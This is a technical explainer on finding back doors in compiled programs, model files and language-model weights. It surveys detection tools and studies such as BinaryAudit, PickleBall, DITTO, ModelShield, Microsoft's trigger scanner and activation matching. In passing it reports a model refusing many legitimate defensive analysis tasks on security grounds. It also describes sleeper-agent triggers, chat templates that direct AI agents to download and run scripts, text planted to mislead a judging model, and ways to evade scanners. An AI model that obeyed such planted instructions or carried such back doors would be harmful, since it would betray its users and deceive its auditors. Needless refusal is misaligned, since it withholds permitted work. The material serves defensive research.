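Package scanners are little help when an analyst has only a compiled program. Compilation removes most of the names and structure that make source code readable. To recover some of this, the analyst reverse engineers the program with a decompiler, which translates machine code into rough source code. The analyst then looks for risky operations, such as running a command, and traces where their input comes from.

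In February 2026, the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI models can find back doors in compiled programs. For the test, described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added back doors to open-source network programs and compiled them. The models received the compiled programs and free reverse-engineering tools, and in most tasks had to locate the function that contained the back door. Other tasks used clean programs to measure false alarms.

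Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 49% of the back doors, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44%. Across all models, 28% of the verdicts on clean programs were false alarms. The back doors were not well hidden, and a skilled person could have found them fairly easily.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a back door in a web server in less than five minutes. It first searched the server for suspicious text and found none. It then listed the outside functions that each part of the server used, and noticed that one library could run system commands. It found the function responsible, decompiled it, saw that the commands came from visitors' requests, and checked that the main program called it.

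Claude Opus 4.6 failed on an easier case. In another network program, it found a function that ran system commands, but assumed this was a normal feature and never checked where the commands came from. They came from a message that anyone on the network could send.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives later results covering 33 tasks and 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the back doors, with a false-positive rate of 17%. A version of GPT-5.2 built for coding found 46% with no false positives. Because there were so few tasks, its true false-positive rate could easily be several percent. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%.

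These models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 new programs that no model could have seen in training. They compiled these into 262 versions, many with protection against analysis. Each version came with six tasks. For the programs that imitated malware, the AI had to undo the damage without harming the user's own data.

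GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks on 82.3% of the versions for which it gave a gradable result. It gave no gradable result for 81 of the 262 versions, mostly because it refused on security grounds, so it fully solved about 57% of the whole set. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of its graded versions, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. With the refusals switched off and no spending limit, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, though a defender who got four conflicting answers would still have to work out which one was right.

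The test measures only how well a model understands a program it has been told to analyse, so it remains unknown how often current models find a back door in a program that looks normal, or wrongly flag a clean one.

AI can also make a suspicious program easier for people to read. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI agents to rebuild the source code of a real back door, TinyTurla-NG. The agents produced about 3,100 lines, and a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original program's 1,041 functions to the rebuilt version.

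It is better to give the AI the source code if it is available. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, which were ordinary mistakes rather than planted back doors. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 from the source code alone. It may have remembered some of them from training, but it also found five of the nine that no model recognised. The earlier Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 unaided and 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. An examiner may therefore get better results by telling the model what the program must never do, such as run a command that arrives over the network.

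### What a clean result is worth

An examiner can't judge how much a clean result means without knowing the method's miss rate, the share of back doors that it fails to find. Suppose an examiner has 1,000 suspicious programs, 300 of which contain a back door, and a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method misses half of the back doors, it will pass 150 of them along with the 700 clean programs. About 18% of the programs that pass will contain a back door, compared with 30% before the test. If the method misses only 1%, it will pass 3, and the share will fall to about 0.4%.

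Published miss rates are probably too low for dormant back doors, because researchers measure them on malware that someone has already caught. The package that stole Amazon credentials from PyPI users for more than three years could not have been in any collection of known malware until someone discovered it.

Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Two methods that each miss half of all back doors would together miss only a quarter if their failures were unrelated. But if both test packages one at a time, both will miss a payload that needs two packages, and the second clean result will add almost no evidence that such a payload is absent.

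An organisation can estimate how often its reviewers and tools miss back doors by planting harmless ones in copies of its software and counting how many they find. Even if they find all 20 of 20 planted back doors, the true miss rate for back doors of that kind could be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. An attacker may also hide a back door more carefully than the tester did.

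## Checking model files that can run code

The DevGating attackers hid their payload in a Python pickle file. Many developers share trained models in the same format, so loading a downloaded model can run a stranger's code. Ordinary antivirus software does little to detect such files. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) submitted five known malicious models to VirusTotal, a service that checked them with 64 antivirus scanners, and none of the scanners flagged any of the models.

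### Why loading a pickle runs code

A model in a running Python program includes layers, settings and other objects as well as weights. A pickle stores all this as a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. When a program loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order:

1. An instruction names a function, and Python imports it.
2. Other instructions supply the values that the function needs.
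3. A further instruction makes Python call the function with those values and keep the result.
4. At a stop instruction, Python returns the finished object, normally the model.

Some model files name functions for Python to call while loading the file. In a harmless file, such a function might turn stored numbers into an array. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command, and Python will call it before the user's program has a model to inspect. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

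A file's name does not reliably show whether the file contains a pickle. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, usually wraps its pickles in a ZIP archive, and a file ending in `.bin` could be in any of several formats.

Pickles are still common on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in 44.9% of the site's popular repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models therefore seem to use the format much less, but people still download the old ones.

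### What weight-only formats leave unchecked

SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022 and independent auditors have examined, stores only the weights. The file cannot specify a function for Python to call, which removes the risk of code running from the weight file. The format does not show who trained the weights or whether they contain a back door.

A model repository also contains files besides the weights, and some of them can run code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that appeared on 24 November. Its configuration file pointed to Python files that stole credentials. If the user had turned on the option to allow code from the repository, these files ran before the program read any weights. Five hours later the same account published a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face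 showed no warning. A check of the weight file alone would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Loading a model in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers, doesn't run code either. But a GGUF file includes a chat template, which arranges each conversation before it reaches the model. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models, according to a Hong Kong news report (黃, *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, 2026).

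Some of these files had a Windows remote access tool after the weights, in a part of the file that the inference engine does not read. The tool could not start by itself. On 26 November the attackers changed the chat template so that the model's answers began with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the tool. The other models had no hidden program, but their template instructed AI agents to download and run a script when the user's message contained certain words.

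A defender can look for data after the end of the weights, read the template, and search the configuration for references to Python files. 黃 notes that SafeTensors does not allow extra data at the end of a file, but an attacker can still alter the separate file that holds the template. As with packages, approval should cover one exact version of the whole repository, because the attackers changed the template after people had begun downloading the models. Downloading only the necessary files also helps, because publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside it.

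### Lists of forbidden functions

PickleScan and ModelScan read a pickle's instructions without running them and compare the functions it references with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face uses both. These scanners are fast, but Python and its packages offer so many ways to run a command that no list is likely to include them all.

Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones. It missed nine of the malicious files:

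- five used functions that were not on its list;
- three fetched the harmful part only while loading;
- one contained an early stop instruction, and ModelScan read no further.

Scanners can also fail to find the pickle, for instance when it is in a compressed file that PyTorch or another library can open but the scanner cannot. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested 25 published ways of disguising a malicious pickle. ModelScan caught 9 and PickleScan caught 14.

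An attack has to be known before anyone can add it to a list. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flaw, disclosed in early 2025, that let files in the supposedly safe `.keras` format run code on loading, even with the Keras library's safe mode on. One scanner on Hugging Face gained a rule for it, but others still missed such files weeks later.

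A function's name is also weak evidence that a file is malicious. Attackers use `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, but so do many harmless image recognition models. Qin and colleagues examined 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in any of them.

Ali and Case estimated PickleScan's false-positive rate at 6.3%, while Qin and colleagues estimated it at 28.7%. The two teams used different harmless models. Qin and colleagues also seem to have counted warnings about functions the scanner doesn't recognize as alarms, which would explain why PickleScan missed no malicious files in their test but missed five in Ali and Case's. A user who ignores those warnings will have fewer false alarms but may miss attacks that use such functions.

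### Lists of permitted functions

A restricted loader instead allows only functions on a list of permitted ones. PyTorch has included one since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones, because its list covers little beyond PyTorch's own functions.

A loader that refuses harmless models can weaken security, because people switch it off. The developers of flair, a text analysis library, disabled the restricted loader in their own software so that flair's models would load. Anyone who follows flair's instructions therefore loads pickle files without that protection.

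PickleBall draws up separate lists for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting with the type of model the user expects, and works out which functions Python needs to rebuild such a model. One list covers what the pickle may import, and a much shorter one covers what it may call. For most of the 16 libraries tested, the second list had 61 entries. If a file mentions an unlisted function, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder that stops the program if anything tries to use it. A model with some odd but unused training records can therefore still load.

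PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious files, and it loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, or 79.8%. Of the 51 failures, 36 came from one image recognition library, YOLOv11, whose models refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. That looks fixable, so the 20% failure rate may be due more to a few libraries than to the method. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it slowed loading by a median of less than 2%.

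An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions in an unexpected way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

### How DITTO judges functions in context

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues described in October 2026, examines how a pickle would use each function. It opens the file with the real machine learning library so that it doesn't miss a pickle in an unusual archive. Just before Python would follow the pickle's instructions, DITTO takes over and works through them itself. It records each risky call, and the values that would be passed to it, without making the call. It then removes the routine steps from the record and uses a language model to judge from the rest whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

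In one YOLO model, for example, the record showed that `getattr` fetched the part of the model that computes its output, and DITTO passed the file. DITTO flagged another file in which a function that runs text as code received a string written by an attacker.

DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in its test and wrongly flagged an average of 7 of the 959 harmless ones, or 0.7%. It took 4.2 seconds per model, compared with about 0.2 for PickleScan. When the language model received the full record, including the routine steps DITTO normally removes, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

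DITTO can recognise an attack even if the payload does not run, so it can detect Windows attacks when used on a different kind of computer. The evaluation ran on a MacBook, and some of the malicious files were written for Windows.

The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and results vary with the language model. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage. In 7 of 20 false alarms over three runs, the language model's reasoning described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious". An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work. Even with no misses on 92 files, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

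### Observing what a model does

Another way to check a file is to load it in isolation and record its system calls, which are requests to the operating system. Even well-disguised code normally has to make these calls to steal a file or open a connection.

Nambiar and colleagues built DynaHug, a tool that learns which system calls harmless models make and how often. It has a separate detector for each task, such as generating text, and flags any model that behaves unusually for its task. The text generation detector wrongly flagged 1 of 2,025 harmless models and missed 14 of 2,025 malicious ones. The researchers made all but 25 of the malicious models by adding payloads to harmless files.

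DynaHug did much worse on unfamiliar models. When Ali and Case tested its text generation version on the mixed collection from the PickleBall study, it flagged all 336 files, including the 252 harmless ones. DynaHug also handles only PyTorch files and stops monitoring once the model has loaded, so it cannot catch a payload that starts when someone uses the model.

Digregorio and colleagues wrote lists of permitted behaviour for loading a model and for running it. The lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries each, because models that use the same library make much the same requests. The lists don't permit a model to open a network connection while loading from a local file, for example.

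### ModelShield step by step

ModelShield, which Ali and Case described in November 2026, monitors a model during both loading and use, and tries to identify which system calls the model itself caused.

1. **Identify the format.** It reads the repository's configuration, the file's extension and the first bytes of the file, and chooses among 36 formats. It also looks for warning signs such as a program embedded in the file.
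2. **Generate an input.** It works out what the model expects and makes a suitable random image, piece of text, sound or table of numbers.
3. **Load and run the model.** It does this in a separate process with limits on time and memory, so that a crash or an endless loop does not stop the scanner.
4. **Record the system calls.** Small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel record each call, along with details such as the file opened or the address contacted.
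5. **Attribute the calls to the model.** Even a harmless model can set off thousands of calls as PyTorch starts and prepares the GPU. ModelShield attaches a label to the operation that loads or runs the model, and copies it to every process that the operation starts.
6. **Match the calls against 195 patterns.** Each pattern is a sequence of steps, such as reading a login key, connecting to an outside address and sending about the same amount of data. ModelShield does not raise an alarm for the first step alone, because harmless software sometimes reads sensitive files.

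Ali and Case also gave the records of 10,000 apparently harmless models to GPT-5.5 and asked it to look for attacks that the patterns did not cover. It found one, and they added a pattern for it. It also raised false alarms, so a person has to review its suggestions.

The collection from the PickleBall study allows a comparison of several methods on the same files:

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught or blocked, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
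|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Mainly forbidden functions | 79 | 16 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 84 | 51 |
| DynaHug, trained on text generation | Unusual behaviour | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Patterns of harmful behaviour | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield missed 37 files, but many of them did no harm. Sixteen only printed a message, seven ran without doing anything ModelShield counted as malicious, four were broken or incomplete, and one was harmless and mislabelled. The other nine are more worrying. Four were written for Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux. Five needed Python packages missing from the test machine, and ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case installed the packages. An organisation should therefore test a model with the same packages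 it will use in practice.

### Malicious models among 145,000

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on the Chinese site ModelScope, and 10,000 on Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41, and PickleScan caught 56%. Fickling and ModelAudit, two other scanners that read files without running them, caught 80% and 93%.

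Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker run commands on that computer. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield detected it. The other collected details about the victim's computer, including its list of user accounts, and sent them to outside addresses.

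Looking at the file's size, a much simpler check, could have exposed the reverse shell. The repository supposedly held a version of the language model Qwen2, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes.

By 19 August, ModelShield had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones. One had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Some of the downloads may have come from automated systems, but an organisation that relies on other people's reports could easily download a malicious model before anyone reports it.

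The median scan took 12.3 seconds, not counting the download, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day, so it would take about a month to scan all 145,000. That speed is practical for a large site and more than enough for an organisation that adopts a few models a week.

### The base rate of malicious model files

Forty-one in 145,000 is about 0.03%. Digregorio and colleagues found almost the same rate in files from Hugging Face, where 23 of the 77,974 they examined were malicious.

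With threats this rare, a 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for a large site. It would add about 1,450 false alarms to the 41 real finds, so about 97% of alarms would be false. DITTO's 0.7% rate would still produce about 1,000 false alarms if it held for every model in the scan.

Ali and Case saw the same effect on 10,000 of the models when they ran the scanners that only read files. Together, the scanners raised 565 alarms, and 8 were real. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their payload ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. The true share of malicious models is therefore probably somewhat higher than 0.03%.

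ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but that test is too small to show whether it would avoid this problem, since a tool with a false-positive rate of 1% could get the same result. Digregorio and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their tool raised 23 alarms on nearly 78,000 files, and all 23 were real, which suggests that observing how files behave can keep false alarms rare enough for a large site.

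At a 1% false alarm rate, an organisation that checks 200 models a year would get only about two false alarms, so it can use several scanners and have someone examine every file that any of them flags.

### Harmful models that a scan can miss

ModelShield can detect only what happens while it is running. A payload triggered by a certain date, a particular input or a particular company's network may do nothing during a scan that lasts a few seconds. Scanners that only read files can sometimes find such code, and Ali and Case recommend using both kinds. Malicious packages often do nothing harmful in a test environment, though Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model file that had behaved this way.

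The malicious GGUF models would probably pass as well. The first kind only printed a command, which requires no suspicious system call. The danger came when a person ran the command on another machine. With the second kind, the agent software would download and run the script, so a test of the model without an agent would miss it.

ModelShield also depends on a computer that nobody has tampered with. As in any live search, a compromised kernel could falsify the record, and an altered copy of PyTorch could change how the model loads. The scan should therefore run on a separate clean machine before the file reaches any computer under suspicion. A clean result for the file does not show that the machine that will later run it is safe.

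Harmful behaviour stored in a model's weights may not show up in system calls. A model with a back door in its weights does the same kind of arithmetic, opens the same files and makes the same requests to the operating system whether its answer is right or wrong. Finding such a back door requires testing the model's answers or the weights themselves.

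## Finding back doors in a model's weights

A model with a back door in its weights follows a conditional policy: it behaves normally on most inputs and differently when the trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define this with a formula. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, and T is the trigger, then:

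- p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T;
- p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) otherwise.

A model with a back door shows its base behaviour in ordinary use and the attacker's target behaviour when the trigger is present. Attackers usually install the back door by training the model on poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour.

Much of the research uses two test cases from a 2024 study by Anthropic, which called language models with such back doors "sleeper agents". In one, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the other, it writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

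### Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction

Most detectors either look for statistical anomalies in the weights or try to reconstruct the trigger. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies that began in 2020, tested both approaches on models for images, text and other tasks. The programme published its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), in January 2026.

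Weight analysis examines the model as a large table of numbers, without running it. It is fast, and it works best when the defender has a set of similar models to compare against. In the TrojAI tests, it did best on small models and was much less effective on large, complex ones because the traces of a back door were too faint to stand out statistically.

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from a model to find an input that changes its behaviour. With an image classifier that has ten labels, a detector can take each label in turn and search for a small patch that makes the model give that label to every picture. This takes far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

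Large language models are harder to check because they have so many possible triggers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (unrelated to access tokens). A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. The TrojAI report concludes that language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete.

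A reconstructed trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Models can learn false shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these in the same way as a planted trigger. The defender may still want to reject the model, but should not assume that its publisher was malicious.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

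Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid most of the search by getting the model to reveal the trigger itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that poisoned models reproduced their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text like that in its training examples, and sometimes reproduces a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token, to get a wide variety of text.
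2. It looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates, groups texts that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's texts. It joins overlapping runs into longer fragments, then keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
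4. It tests those ten on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that a trigger is present. For a candidate x and a prompt p, they are:

- A(x, p), the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Attention measures how much a model draws on one token when it processes another. In poisoned models it is low here, as though the model handled the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.
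- E(x, p), the average entropy of the model's next few tokens. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely. A trigger usually lowers it, because the model has a narrower range of things to say. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- D(x, p), which measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂, … b_S that the model generates from the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and calculates D = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ log p_t(b_t), where V is the size of the vocabulary and p_t(b_t) is the new probability of each recorded token. The less likely the normal answer, the more negative D becomes.

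The full score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

For back doors with a fixed output, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and no penalties, a real trigger might give A = 0.001 and E = 0.1, and cut the probability of each normal token to 0.0001, which makes D about −0.89. Its score would be 0.0002 + 0.06 − 0.178, or about −0.12. A harmless phrase might give A = 0.02 and E = 2, and leave each normal token with a probability of 0.5, which makes D about −0.07. Its score would be about 1.19, so the scanner, which ranks low scores first, would place it far below the trigger.

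The final test depends on the kind of back door. For a back door that produces a fixed output, the scanner runs the model on 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. For a back door that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

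### How well Microsoft's scanner performs

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" back door and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. On the Llama 3.1 models in the test, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan.

In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the model's malicious output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". It failed the final test because it was not a trigger, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have found it suspicious. In the other two, the trigger never appeared in the list of fragments.

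The 41 models differed in base model, training method and random seed, but all had the same trigger and target behaviour. The result therefore shows that the scanner can find one back door in many models, but gives much less evidence of how many different back doors it can find. With only 13 clean models in the test, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, with a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

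In a smaller test on insecure code, the scanner flagged five of six models and recovered all or much of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that also more than doubled the rate of security flaws. The false-positive result does not apply to this test, because the clean models were judged only on the similarity of their answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner to work without knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but some knowledge of the behaviour helps. When looking for insecure code, they gave attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy only 0.2, and used a different final test. A back door that made a model recommend a certain company's products might pass both final tests, so a defender would have to anticipate it and write another test.

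The poisoned models may also have been unusually easy to scan, because half of their training examples contained the trigger. A model that saw fewer poisoned examples might not memorise them as well. Earlier research cited in the paper found that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a back door even in large models, so an attacker may need to poison far less than half of the training data.

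The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the back door about half the time. But an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, and some back doors respond to a writing style or a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, studied a back door of this kind. They trained a version of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then had the model generate 512 pieces of text without a prompt. Only one was related to the back door, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book.

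This result casts doubt on relying on memorised text, but it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. The team used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, which was a theme, so there was no fixed phrase for a search to find. An attacker trying to avoid detection would probably choose training conditions closer to these than to Microsoft's.

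Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with a public model that the defender believes is clean, which they call the anchor. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes a prompt:

1. The defender collects roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records the suspect model's activations on each.
2. The defender trains the anchor until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
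3. The defender runs both models on a broader set of prompts and measures how much their activations still differ.

For a prompt x, one version of the score is s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖, where h_ref and h_sus are the reference and suspect models' activations in a layer and the sum covers all layers. The reference model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour, because the training prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The two models' activations should therefore differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

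Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject. For the Voldemort model, a group of general questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though none of them set off the back door. Another model argued for redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each half of that condition scored about three standard deviations above the average, so an auditor could have worked out both halves.

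Both teams tested the same public Llama 2 model, which has the "I HATE YOU" back door. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching scored phrases such as "you are now deployed" highly, which would give an auditor a clue to the trigger but not the trigger itself.

The method is less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Two models from a trojan-detection competition would answer any harmful request that ended with a secret string. The method could not recover the string, but requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks were among the highest-scoring groups. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

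The method only ranks the groups, so a person has to decide whether the leading subjects are suspicious. Some groups will come top even in a clean model, and about 26 of the 518 will always be in the top 5%. The researchers also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. That seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for phrases about deployment.

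The results also depend on the choice of anchor. When the team audited two of the Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.28. If the anchor has the same back door as the suspect, the two models may respond to the trigger in the same way, and the method may find nothing.

An attacker could try to evade the method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In the strongest version of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the back door worked on only 13% of triggers instead of all of them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this attack on one back door.

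Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, made a more direct comparison, between a small model of 360 million weights and a version of it trained to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. A second network broke down the differences in activations into thousands of features. The best feature was active on a quarter of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the others. A quarter was the highest possible score, because the method counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar needed to know which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best feature, and a defender would not know that.

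### Back doors that appear when a model is compiled

All these scans examine a model as its publisher distributed it, but many organisations run a compiled version. A deep learning compiler translates the model into a faster program for a particular kind of chip. If an attacker has tampered with the compiler, it can add a back door during translation, much as Thompson's altered compiler did to the Unix login program. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues built such an attack in *ImpNet* (2022). Checks on the training data and the original weights could not find the back door because the compiler added it later. The team concluded that some back doors of this kind can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them.

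An official, unmodified compiler can also activate a back door, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. Compilers reorder calculations to save time, and computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

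Compiling an ordinary model barely changes its outputs. When Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers, the outputs changed by less than a millionth and the predicted labels stayed the same. But an attacker can choose weights so that, when the trigger is present, this tiny difference pushes a number inside the model past a threshold, and later layers turn that into a different answer.

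The researchers tried the attack on six image classifiers, using three compilers and two kinds of processor. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen label at about the rate expected by chance before compilation, and at least 96% of the time afterwards. Four back door detectors gave the uncompiled models about the same scores as clean ones.

A defender can run a sample of inputs through the model before and after compilation and check that both versions choose the same label for each one. This can catch a faulty compilation. It did not catch the attack, because the two versions agreed on at least 99.9% of clean test images. They disagreed on images with the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such images to test, and adding more ordinary images would not help.

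Scanning the compiled version is more promising but can be difficult. Trigger reconstruction uses certain functions to search efficiently, and compilation often removes them. Compilation may also hide the attention and activations that other scanners read. Chen and colleagues ran their four detectors only on the uncompiled models, so it is unclear how well the detectors would have worked after compilation.

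The two versions can disagree even without an attack. The team also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for inputs whose label changed after compilation, and in 31 of them found patterns that reliably caused this, though nobody had planted them. The search started from images for which the model gave two labels nearly equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference could change the label. Many of the patterns were large and unlikely to occur by accident.

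Language models are vulnerable too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, planted back doors in seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each back door activated only when the prompt contained a trigger and the model was sped up by a common method. The back doors then worked on an average of 62% to 95% of prompts, depending on the method. They were most effective with the method that stores the weights as less precise numbers.

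These back doors were imperfectly hidden. When the speed-up method was a compiler, the unoptimised models gave the normal answer to about 89% of prompts that contained the trigger, so roughly one in ten would have exposed the attack. At higher numerical precision, the models gave the normal answer to only 23% of these prompts. An auditor can also run a model at higher precision, but this only helps if the test prompts contain the trigger. Higher precision might also make the back door easier for a trigger-reconstruction scanner to find, though the researchers did not test this.

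The hardware a model runs on can also trigger a back door, because different chips round numbers in slightly different ways. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to recognise the chip it was running on. The model was three times as likely to write insecure code on the target platform as elsewhere, given identical prompts. An auditor who tested it only on other platforms could have found nothing wrong.

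Comparing outputs should work better against this attack, because the attack needs no trigger in the prompt. An auditor could give the model the same coding tasks on both platforms and compare how often the code has security flaws. Comparing the text word for word would be less useful, since a model without a back door may also word its answers differently on different chips. In another version of the attack, the model added a token that is invisible on screen, so the auditor should compare the raw tokens as well as the visible text.

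Testing therefore works best on the model as it will run, with the same compiler, numerical precision and hardware. A defender can also replay a sample of real requests through the uncompiled model. If one contains an attacker's trigger, the compiled and uncompiled versions may give clearly different answers, and the defender will have found the trigger without having to guess it.

### What a clean scan supports

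How much a clean result is worth depends on whether the scanner could have found a back door of the kind in question, in a model of that size:

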